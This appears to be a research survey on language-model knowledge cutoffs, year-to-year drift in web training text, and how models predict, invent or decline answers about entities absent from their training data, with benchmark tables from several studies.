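A model's weights don't record the date of the last document it was trained on. The model produces its cutoff as it does any other fact, from text that mentions one, but most of its pretraining text is older than the model and can't mention its cutoff. The date has to come from fine-tuning, instructions in the prompt, or text about other models. OpenAI's early ChatGPT models had a cutoff of September 2021, and many of their transcripts are on the web, so GPT-OSS-120B may well have learned the date from those. The imbalance between old and recent text also makes the cutoff harder to infer, since a model trained on little text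 about its final year has little basis for inferring that the year happened.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on dated facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 American economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions from 1999 to 2026. For each fact, one question asks the model to choose the right value. A second question lists every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess, so each answer includes a claim about the model's own knowledge.

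Many of these values barely change from month to month, so a model could score well by repeating the previous month's value. Qian and colleagues therefore measure accuracy only on 1,340 facts, leaving out every number that repetition would get right. On Federal Reserve decisions, where "unchanged" is correct in 78% of months, they give equal weight to increases, cuts and no change. Chance accuracy is then about 27%.

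GPT-5 got 76% of those facts right but chose "I know this value" for only 38% of the full set. These percentages cover different sets of facts, so a better measure is its accuracy when it chose "I do not know", which was 61%. For example, it chose "I do not know" for Intel's closing price in January 2021 and then picked the correct value, $55.51. Smaller models chose "I know this value" too often. Two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion weights chose it for about 70% of the facts, but their accuracy was 36% to 37%.

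Qian and colleagues use a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 as a baseline. They date the end of its knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy stays more than halfway from chance to that baseline. They date the end of its claims to the last quarter in which its claim rate stays above half its 2015 to 2020 level.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Date the model gives | Reported cutoff |
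|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | third quarter of 2024 | third quarter of 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | third quarter of 2024 | fourth quarter of 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | first quarter of 2023 | second quarter of 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | second quarter of 2021 | first quarter of 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

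GPT-5 is reliable about its own cutoff date but not about individual facts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 give exactly the cutoff date their developers state, but their knowledge of these facts ended well before it. They most likely learned the date itself and repeat it regardless of what they know about the months before it.

The measured dates also depend on the kind of fact. On the news questions in *LLMLagBench*, the likely cutoff for both Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o is October 2023, which for Llama 3.3 is more than two years later than in FinDendro. About ten news outlets covered the average story in *LLMLagBench*, whereas few pages repeat the average yen exchange rate for a given month. Llama 3.3's training text could have included a good deal about 2022 without the model learning that year's share prices. FinDendro's dates also depend on the threshold. When it is set a third of the way above chance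 instead of half, the gap between GPT-4o's measured and claimed cutoffs grows from one quarter to six.

A model's stated knowledge also changes with the prompt. Qian and colleagues told each model to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the fact. GPT-5's share of "I already know the outcome" answers fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The instruction therefore changed how GPT-5 labelled its answers but had almost no effect on what it could recall.

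Instructions can also make a model look better informed. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes part of Claude Opus 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before a user's question. The passage describes a dispute over export controls from after the training-data cutoff and states that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice". Someone who asked Claude about the dispute in the app could conclude that its training data was newer than it is. Researchers measuring parametric knowledge therefore need to omit that system prompt or avoid every event it mentions.

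## What changes when only the age of the corpus changes

Commercial models differ in size, design and fine-tuning as well as in the dates of their text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the collection date. Researchers can come closer to isolating it by training the same design several times on equal amounts of text from different periods.

### Predicting news written after training

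In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained pairs of models with 287 million weights each. They trained one model in each pair on documents up to September 2017, and the other, the control, on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They then had both models predict the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, none of which were in either model's training data.

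| Collection | Control's perplexity | Older model's perplexity | Increase | Share of control's text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (news) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| CustomNews (news) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |

The increase is larger where more of the control's text came from the test years, so 16% is not a general rate at which models get worse over time. In all three collections, the older model fell further behind the control from month to month. Adding 60% more weights lowered the older model's perplexity by 5.5% but did not slow the decline. By late 2019, the smaller control outperformed the enlarged older model.

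Perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and the older model did badly on politicians whose positions had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo. Its performance also declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. But most of the overall increase in perplexity came from common nouns, which are much more frequent than names.

Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 "emerging new words", such as Novichok, the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. Each occurs at least 50 times in the test documents and was either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words and 22 on all words. On a new word's first appearance in a document, perplexity was 695. On the second, it fell to 76 if the first appearance was still within the stretch of text the model could use, because the model could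 copy the word. Otherwise, it rose above 2,700.

Two other tests show that missing text matters less when the prompt contains the relevant article. Lazaridou and colleagues trained models on news up to each year from 2012 to 2019 and asked them who held particular government posts in 2019. Models whose training text ended earlier were substantially less accurate. They also asked two models questions about news articles from 2009, with the article in the prompt. A model whose training text ended in 2008 scored exactly the same as one whose text ran through 2009.

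### Pretraining dates and fine-tuning dates

Fine-tuning a model on recent examples might be expected to make up for old pretraining text. To test this, researchers needed a measure of how much performance a model loses per year of mismatch, and Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, supplied one. If $A(s,t)$ is the score on year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, their measure amounts to

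$$D(s,t) = \begin{cases} A(s,t) - A(t,t) & \text{if } s < t \\[2pt] A(t,t) - A(s,t) & \text{if } s > t \end{cases}$$

and they fit a straight line to $D$ across the training years. Reversing the subtraction makes a loss negative when the training text is too old and positive when it is too new, so one line fits both sides. Its slope is the number of points lost per year.

Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on examples from different years. Over five years, its score for identifying a politician's party from a tweet fell by as much as 40 points, while its score for guessing a restaurant review's star rating fell by about one.

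In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) also varied the pretraining year. They built four versions of C4, from pages captured up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. They then fine-tuned every model on each available year of examples for five of the same tasks.

| Task | Points lost per year of fine-tuning mismatch | Points lost per year of pretraining mismatch |
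|---|---|---|
| Which outlet published an article | 5.63 | 0.59 |
| Summarising a news article | 2.91 | 0.73 |
| A politician's party, from a tweet | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organisation | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Which of two AI conferences accepted a paper | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Average | 2.84 | 0.41 |

Fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not remove the effect of the pretraining text's date. The effect is modest, at 0.41 points a year, which would add up to about 3.7 points over the nine years between the oldest and newest versions of C4. Scores fell whether the pretraining text was newer or older than the test, but more steeply when it was older. A model with only 20 million weights lost 0.08 points a year on average, perhaps because it was too small to make use of such differences.

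The task that depends most directly on names, labelling a name in a tweet, has one of the two smallest pretraining effects. The tweet gives the model clues about an unfamiliar name, so the task doesn't test whether the model has heard of it. The political task also changed in a way unrelated to names. In the tweets Luu and colleagues collected, Republicans outnumbered Democrats by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the task from changes in the language, which they consider hard to do.

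### One model for each year of the web

Thomas and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments. They trained a separate 411-million-weight model on each year of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. They used 8.2 billion tokens and the same settings for every model, so within a corpus only the year of the text differs.

Some years' text is harder to predict than others', whatever a model learned from. Thomas and colleagues therefore compare each model with the one trained on the test year itself. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, the excess loss is

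$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Suppose a model trained on 2014 text has a loss of 3.00 on text from 2020, and a model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 2.85. The excess loss is 0.15. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the perplexity of the model trained on 2014 text is 16% higher ($e^{0.15} \approx 1.16$).

In all three corpora, the excess loss was lowest when the two years were close and grew smoothly as they moved apart. It was also higher when a model trained on an earlier year predicted text from a later one than in the reverse case. This is expected if part of the loss comes from new things in the world, since a 2020 crawl contains plenty of text about 2014 but a 2014 crawl contains nothing about what happened in 2020. Late crawls also include many old pages, which makes older text even easier for the later model to predict.

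However, the years refer to when Common Crawl captured the pages, and its methods also changed over time. When it widened its coverage in 2017, the mix of topics in all three corpora shifted more than in any other year. A model trained on the narrower crawls of 2013 to 2016 would therefore do worse on later text even if nothing had happened in the world. The wider coverage could also cause some of the asymmetry, because a model trained on many kinds of site should handle a narrow selection better than a model trained on a narrow selection handles many kinds of site.

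Pages also became longer and easier to compress, and the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech drifted away from those of 2013. Thomas and colleagues represented the meaning of each document as a list of numbers and compared the yearly averages. The drift within one corpus was about as large as the distance in 2013 between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which different teams had built with different filters. The filters' quality scores barely moved in most years, so the filters don't explain the drift. AI-written text can't explain most of it either, because the drift began well before ChatGPT.

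Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all FineWeb-Edu text up to a given year with models trained on only the latest five years of that text. The models trained on only recent text usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but they had no clear advantage on arXiv papers.

### Old test scores as a guide to new performance

If text changes from year to year, a model's score on old test questions may be a poor guide to its score on new ones. Thomas and colleagues checked this by keeping the models fixed and changing the date of the test. They ran 19 open models (counting the reasoning mode of six of them separately) on 12 datasets with dated examples, including patents, court opinions, medical abstracts and reports of software flaws. They used the score from one year to predict the score in a later year. The prediction error grew steadily as the gap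 went from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew most.

Most published benchmark scores average over all the dates in the test. That average predicted the next year's score with an error of 3.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the latest year's score alone. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with monthly release dates, the errors were 15.5 points for the average of earlier months and 8.5 for the latest month.

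An average of past scores can also preserve an outdated ranking. In a test that asks for the subject category of arXiv papers, the average ranked Llama 3.1 70B first in all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to predict, but a Qwen3 model in reasoning mode was the best in ten of them.

These shifts can occur even when the test contains nothing unknown to the model. Two Gemma 3 models, whose training data runs to August 2024, judged whether Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019 were genuine. Their scores rose substantially over those years, and old scores again predicted later ones less well than recent scores did. All the posts predate the cutoff, so the change must come from the posts themselves.

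### Models that stop at a set date

Financial researchers have reason to want models with a strict cutoff, because a model that "predicts" a share price from 2018 may have read about it in its training text. Several teams have therefore trained series of models, each limited to text from before a set date.

| Series | Cutoffs | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | each year, 2011 to 2022 | 2.5 billion tokens per model, 60% news and 40% Wikipedia |
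| ChronoGPT | each year, 1999 to 2024 | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then 65 billion more added year by year |
| DatedGPT | each year, 2013 to 2024 | about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu per model |

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) come closest to varying the date alone. In *Time Machine GPT*, they trained every TiMaGPT model on the same mix of sources and the same amount of text. They used these models to test a common shortcut, training a newer model further on old text so that it resembles a model from the past, and found that this doesn't remove what the model has already learned. They adapted their 2022 model in this way and measured its perplexity on the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Perplexity was still too low in models adapted to dates well before the leaders took office, and models adapted to dates before the pandemic still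 showed knowledge of the word COVID-19.

Drinkall and colleagues also report that general benchmark scores stay level across the twelve years, which would mean that the models differ only in the information they contain. The evidence for this is weak, because on two of the five benchmarks the models score about 25% and 51%, where guessing would give 25% and 50%, and on another all twelve have exactly the same score. Models this small may do equally badly whatever text they are trained on.

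ChronoGPT gives better evidence that language skill doesn't depend on recent text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) found in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* that every model in the series, including the one whose text ends in 1999, beat a GPT-2 model of similar size at choosing the most plausible ending for a short description of an everyday scene. The later models are harder to interpret because they learned from more text as well as newer text. Loss fell sharply starting with the 2013 text, when Common Crawl pages were first included, but the test text also came from Common Crawl, so some of that gain came from familiarity with the source. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes versions that follow instructions, and attributes part of their weakness compared with current models to the time limit on their training text.

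ChronoGPT's year-by-year training also changes the order of the training text. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of order by comparing six-billion-parameter models trained on Common Crawl snapshots in date order with models trained on shuffled text. According to Thomas and colleagues, training in date order gave the models more up-to-date knowledge. Two models whose training text has the same collection date can therefore differ in how current their answers are.

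In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models on roughly equal amounts of text, using Common Crawl's capture dates to set the cutoffs. They measured each model's perplexity on company news headlines from 2013 to 2024. The 2020 model's perplexity turns upwards around 2020 and keeps rising, and the other models show the same pattern at their own cutoffs.

The models' scores on the everyday-scene test suggest that later crawls differ in more than the news they contain. The 2013 model chose the right ending 48.8% of the time and the 2024 model 54.6%, although the test requires no knowledge of recent events. The largest one-year rise, two points, came between the 2016 and 2017 models, when Common Crawl widened its coverage. There is only one model per year, so the timing could be a coincidence.

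Perplexity can reveal a cutoff that direct questions miss. Qian and colleagues tested these three series on the dated financial facts from FinDendro, taking the answer with the highest probability as each model's choice. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% before and after every cutoff, and chance was about 27%. The models had learned so few of these facts that the cutoff made no measurable difference.

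### The share that new entities explain

None of these experiments varied the new names alone, but the figures that Lazaridou and colleagues give for WMT news allow a rough estimate. The 287 emerging words occur 87,636 times in 24,000 test documents. At the collection's average of 551 words per document, that is about 0.66% of the text. The gap in average loss between the older model and the control is

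$$\ln 22.45 - \ln 21.11 = 0.062$$

If the control found the emerging words as easy as an average word, they would account for

$$0.0066 \times (\ln 109.7 - \ln 21.11) = 0.011$$

which is 18% of the gap. Even if the control predicted every one of them perfectly, they would account for only about half. Some of these words, such as the name of New Zealand's prime minister Jacinda Ardern, already existed and had merely become common, which makes the share for new entities smaller. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out new names that occur fewer than 50 times, and it ignores the effect of an unfamiliar name on the prediction of the words around it. For news up to two years after the training text ends, a fifth to a half is a reasonable range.

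No comparable figure exists for general web text, but losses in the reverse direction help to estimate one. A model trained on 2020 pages does worse on 2014 pages than a model trained on 2014 pages does. That loss can't come from entities newer than the model's training text, so it must come from changes in topic, style and crawling, and from older entities that later pages mention less. Models trained on older pages lose more when tested on newer ones, and only this difference could be due to new entities. The wider crawling since 2017 probably accounts for some of it too. New entities are therefore likely to cause a smaller share of the loss for web pages than for news, which mentions new people and events far more often.

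These shares are averages over all words. When the answer to a question is a new name, such as who took over a ministry after the text was collected, nearly all the difficulty comes from the missing name, no matter how little the rest of the language has changed.

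## What models predict about entities they have never seen

A language model will complete a sentence about a storm or a company that does not appear in its training text. The completion is sometimes right, because the name and the rest of the sentence contain clues and new things tend to resemble old ones.

### Clues in the name and the sentence

*Entity Cloze By Date* includes an item on mRNA vaccines whose missing words are "DNA inside the cell". A model could assign this answer a fairly high probability without having learned anything about this kind of vaccine. The words "RNA" and "vaccines" point to medicine and genetics, and the verb "reprogram" narrows the blank to something that carries instructions, such as a cell or a gene. Texts on genetics also often mention RNA, DNA and cells together.

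Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned that fact or because the name sounds Swedish. A model may also answer from the prompt's wording alone, giving "London" for an invented Adam Doe because "London" often follows "was born in".

To collect clear cases of this, Saynova and colleagues put invented names into such sentences and kept the answers that a model repeated across several rewordings. The model cannot have memorised anything about these people, so a consistent answer must come from the name or the wording. The researchers also re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier research had treated as recalled. They judged that the model likely relied on such cues for 510 of them, and that 365 were too obscure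 for it to have memorised.

Newer models also infer a lot from the form of a name. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares them with BISG, a statistical method that estimates a person's race or ethnicity from surname and address. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified surnames missing from the US Census list as accurately as those on it, and the models outperformed BISG most on the missing surnames. Recall of well-known names can't explain this pattern, though the missing surnames may still occur in the training text.

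### How Entity Cloze By Date works

Onoe and colleagues wanted to compare a model's predictions about entities it could have read about with its predictions about entities it could not. They gave each entity the earliest relevant date in Wikidata and kept 2,106 entities from 2017 to 2021. For comparison they added 1,910 popular entities from any period, which they chose by the number of people who had edited the Wikipedia article and the number of links to it. They then built the test items as follows:

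1. Take the entity's article from the September 2021 copy of English Wikipedia, and skip it if it has fewer than 500 words.
2. Set the first paragraph aside, and sample sentences from the rest that mention the entity by name or by an alias.
3. Hide a few words that come after the name and start no more than ten words from it. Half of the hidden spans are noun phrases, and half are random stretches of one to five words.
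4. Keep at most 100 spans for any one entity.

The hidden words come after the name because GPT-Neo can use only the text to the left of a blank. The ten-word limit makes the hidden words more likely to relate to the entity. Onoe and colleagues checked this with T5 on popular entities by replacing the name with "the entity". The median perplexity of a span rose by 32.2% with the limit and 25.9% without it.

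Some hidden words remain easy to guess without knowing the entity. One item hides "all tropical storm watches" in a sentence about what was lifted after Tropical Storm Grace left the Dominican Republic in August 2021. Guessing that phrase only requires knowledge of how weather services work. An item on GPT-2 hides "1.5 billion parameters", which is much harder to work out from the sentence.

Each model receives every item in four versions:

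| Version | Input |
|---|---|
| Original | The sentence with the words hidden |
| No entity | The same, with "the entity" in place of the name |
| Random definition | The original, after the first sentence of another entity's article |
| Definition | The original, after the first sentence of the entity's own article |

### Results for T5, BART and GPT-Neo

Onoe and colleagues tested T5 (770 million weights), GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), and BART (406 million). BART is a Facebook model that, like T5, uses the text on both sides of a blank. They treated entities from 2017 to 2019 as seen in pretraining and those from 2020 and 2021 as unseen. The table gives the perplexity on the hidden words.

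| Model and version | Popular | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, original | 13.02 | 15.39 | 19.43 |
| T5, no entity | 18.28 | 22.35 | 26.69 |
| T5, random definition | 12.10 | 14.33 | 17.34 |
| T5, definition | 11.04 | 11.73 | 13.60 |
| BART, original | 22.70 | 21.09 | 28.79 |
| BART, no entity | 33.33 | 30.56 | 39.25 |
| BART, random definition | 27.69 | 25.59 | 33.74 |
| BART, definition | 21.10 | 17.66 | 22.00 |
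| GPT-Neo, original | 28.61 | 27.81 | 33.36 |
| GPT-Neo, no entity | 54.01 | 51.46 | 54.81 |
| GPT-Neo, random definition | 39.46 | 41.03 | 45.92 |
| GPT-Neo, definition | 23.19 | 19.09 | 22.33 |

All three models predict the newest group worst, and giving them the entity's own definition helps in every case. The name helps too, even when it is new, because its pieces carry some information. Replacing it with "the entity" raises T5's perplexity on the 2020–2021 group by 37%, though Onoe and colleagues acknowledge that some of that increase comes from the awkward phrase itself.

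T5's ten best guesses included the exact hidden words 28.2% of the time for popular entities and 23.0% of the time for entities from 2021, which T5 cannot have read about. T5 can therefore answer many of these items from the sentence alone, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows the entity.

### Seen and unseen entities against the corpus dates

The two labels fit the corpora only roughly. C4 ends in April 2019, so the November 2019 earthquake in Albania is new to T5 even though it is in the "seen" group. Each year supplies the same number of items, so if the 2019 entities are spread evenly over the year, about a fifth of the items in the "seen" group concern entities that are new to T5.

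Onoe and colleagues acknowledge that the Pile's sources run into 2020, so GPT-Neo has the opposite problem. The answer to one "unseen" item is 9 January 2020, the date *The Sun* first used "Megxit" in a headline. Again assuming an even spread, entities from the first three months of 2020 account for an eighth of GPT-Neo's "unseen" items.

A few names are also older than the dates the collection gives them. It lists the iPhone SE under 2020, but Apple launched an earlier phone with that name in 2016. It also lists RNA vaccines under 2020, although researchers had worked on them for decades. C4 contains many patents and journal articles, so T5 had probably read about RNA vaccines, the benchmark's own example.

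Mislabelled items should make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the real effect of being unseen could be larger than reported. The results for single years point to a more serious problem.

| Year of entity | T5, original | T5, no entity | GPT-Neo, original | GPT-Neo, no entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 15.28 | 22.28 | 28.91 | 52.88 |
| 2018 | 14.78 | 21.70 | 27.55 | 53.95 |
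| 2019 | 16.43 | 23.35 | 26.63 | 46.44 |
| 2020 | 19.81 | 28.41 | 33.15 | 53.89 |
| 2021 | 18.60 | 23.26 | 33.81 | 57.61 |

T5's perplexity rises by 11% from the 2018 group of entities to the 2019 group, and GPT-Neo's falls slightly, as expected from the corpus dates. But both models have their largest increase from 2019 to 2020, 21% for T5 and 24% for GPT-Neo, although T5's text ends more than a year before GPT-Neo's newest sources. T5's perplexity rises by 22% between those groups even when "the entity" replaces the name, so most of its increase must come from harder sentences or more surprising answers. Onoe and colleagues note that the 2020 group has many entities related to COVID-19 and far fewer sports events, and they warn against comparing absolute perplexity across years.

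Measuring how much the name helps is fairer, since it compares the same sentence with and without the name. Removing the name raises T5's perplexity by 42% to 47% for each year from 2017 to 2020, but by only 25% for 2021. On the ten-guess measure, the name adds about four percentage points for each year up to 2019, but only 1.3 for 2020 and 1.5 for 2021. T5 therefore seems to know less about the newest names, though the drop comes in 2021 on the first measure and in 2020 on the second. Neither measure drops in 2019. Many entities dated to that year may have been in the news before C4 was collected that April, as planned events and announced products often are.

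### The gain from a definition

Onoe and colleagues rely mainly on the gain from a definition, which also compares each sentence with itself. They report it in points of perplexity. Dividing by the starting value makes the groups easier to compare:

$$g = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{definition}}}{P_{\text{original}}}$$

For T5 on the newest group, this is $(19.43 - 13.60)/19.43$, or 30%.

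| Model | Popular | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| BART | 7% | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-Neo | 19% | 31% | 33% |

Definitions help least with popular entities and most with the newest ones, which suggests that they supply information the weights lack. GPT-Neo, however, gains 35% on entities from 2018, which the Pile covers well, and 33% on entities from 2021, which it cannot cover at all. The Pile's coverage of early 2020 is not enough to explain why these gains are so similar. A large gain therefore doesn't prove that an entity is new to a model.

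A definition can also lower perplexity because it may contain some of the hidden words or help the model recall facts it already had. For T5, the definition of an unrelated entity also lowers perplexity, and this accounts for about a third of the gain on the newest group. Compared with an unrelated definition, the entity's own definition lowers T5's perplexity by 18% for the 2017–2019 group and 22% for the 2020–2021 group, so the gap between the groups shrinks from six percentage points to about three and a half.

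### Inventing, confusing and declining

T5 and GPT-Neo were not trained to decline questions, so they can only guess about a new name. Developers now train chat models to decline questions they cannot answer, with mixed results. Researchers call a made-up answer a hallucination, and the simplest way to cause one is to ask about something that does not exist.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 such names from parts of real ones, for example by joining "Battle for", which is common in the names of historical events, to "Wagner". They discarded any name that occurred in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. They counted any answer that supplied information about one of the remaining names as a hallucination. They tested 23 models, and the table shows how often some of them invented an answer about a made-up event, work or place.

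| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

Most of these models can usually tell that a name is invented when a user asks whether it exists, but they are much more likely to make something up when the user asks about it as if it exists. Newer and larger models are not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than 3.5 Flash on all four questions, and Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights did worse than the version with 14 billion.

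Some wrong answers confuse the unknown name with a known one. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B answered that it was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Other models answered about a real term that looked similar, without mentioning the switch. Jung and Gonen did not count such cases in their measure, although a user could easily miss the switch. Models could make the same mistake with a new product that shares its name with an older one.

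Llama 3.1 invented the least among the open models that Jung and Gonen tested most fully, but it also tended to decline questions about common, real things. Of the 64 responses they read in which models declined to answer, 17% contained false claims about something related.

Made-up names are a reasonable stand-in for emerging entities, because the model's training text contains nothing about either. Models also respond to them much as they do to rare names. Across models and question types, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented names correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real names and at 0.31 with the rate for common ones. But a name assembled from parts of other names may be stranger, or easier to confuse with a real one, than a name that a company or a weather service has chosen.

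Tests with real names also show large differences between models. In *LLMLagBench*, Grok-4's answers about the news get worse starting in late 2024, and its refusals rise sharply at the same point, so it declines many questions about events it has not read about. Li and Shi found that some of their 36 models often replied that they did not know a name, while others always produced a confident biography.

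Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models 15 kinds of question about invented subjects. The models were more likely to invent an answer for relations in which a single linear formula leads from the subject to the answer, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Hernandez and colleagues described such relations in 2024. The formula gives a result for any subject, real or not. For example, one model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States and the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

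Lu and colleagues did not test whether the formula causes the invention. Questions about countries or constellations also have few possible answers, which makes guessing easy. They report that linearity still predicts invention after they allow for this, but that their controls don't fully separate the effect of linearity from the effect of having few possible answers.

### Internal signs of an unfamiliar name

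A model may invent an answer about a new entity because it has no internal signal that distinguishes new names from familiar ones, or because it has one that affects the answer too little. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such a signal in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about players, films, songs and cities, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

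They then examined the models' internal numbers with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks those numbers down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature they calculated the difference between how often it is active on unknown entities and how often it is active on known ones:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The best features worked across all four entity types. In the smaller model, one was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men", but not on the correct names.

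These features also affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, the model declined almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The "unknown" feature weakens the parts of the network that look up an entity's attributes. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

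They labelled a name "unknown" if the model failed some questions about it, so the name could still have appeared in the training text. They therefore also checked 283 songs released after the models' cutoff, and the "unknown" features were more active on these titles. Song titles often reuse older phrases, so some may still have appeared in the training text.

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied the Pythia models and searched their training text, the Pile, to check directly whether names were absent. In a sample of their names, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name occurred at most twice. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the models' internal numbers. For models with more than two billion weights, the probe's AUROC exceeded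 0.9. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The Pythia models nevertheless gave specific answers about the invented people, such as a named birthplace. The larger models assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific answer than to a correct general one, such as "a region in his country". A language model wrote the invented names, so the probe may have learned what such names look like as well as which names the Pile contains. The Pythia models were also not trained to decline questions, so they are a poor guide to how chat models behave.

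Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten more recent chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before the model writes anything, they compare its highest score for a word that would begin an answer with its highest score for a word that would begin a refusal:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of word $t$ after question $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of words that begin phrases such as "I don't know", and $\mathcal{C}$ is every other word. A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's actual behavior 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but was still positive for 27% of them.

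Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or decline to about 5% of the models' components. Some of these push the model towards answering early on, and the ones that push it towards declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read these components directly made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did. The questions had no definite answer or came with too little information, so the result may not fully apply to questions about a new name.

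A model's wrong answer may show where it came from. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six chat models who held posts such as head coach or head of government, including many posts whose holders had changed since the models' cutoffs. They call an answer stale recall if it names someone whose term ended before the cutoff, and confabulation if it matches nobody who held the post. Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, which is stale recall. It also named Slaven Bilić as the coach of NK Lokomotiva, which is confabulation because he does not appear in the club's recorded list of coaches.

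A probe distinguished the two kinds of error with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99. However, an answer labeled a confabulation because it matches nobody in Wikidata may be a correct name that Wikidata lacks. The probe reads the model's state at the first word of the answer, so it may partly detect whether the model has just named a familiar person.

All of these posts are in clubs, companies and governments that have existed for some time. A wholly new organisation has no former head for a model to name, so if a model gives a wrong name for the head of a company founded after its cutoff, it must have invented the link or confused the company with another one.

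## Teaching a trained model about a new entity

A developer can tell a trained model about a new entity by describing it in the prompt or by writing the description into the weights. In 2023, Onoe and colleagues compared the two approaches on models including T5 and GPT-Neo, using real entities dated between January 2020 and September 2021.

### Inferences from a definition

The researchers give a model one sentence that defines an entity, then test it on a different sentence about that entity with some words missing. If the model has learned the definition, the correct words should become more probable. They also test it on sentences about other entities, because an update is of little use if it damages what the model already knew. They restore the original weights after each update, so each result reflects learning about a single entity.

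They used three sets of test sentences:

| Test | Items | Entities | Items whose answer appears in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity Inferences | 170 | 85 | 92 |
| ECBD | 1,000 | 208 | 29 |
| ECBD-Easy | 152 | 74 | 152 |

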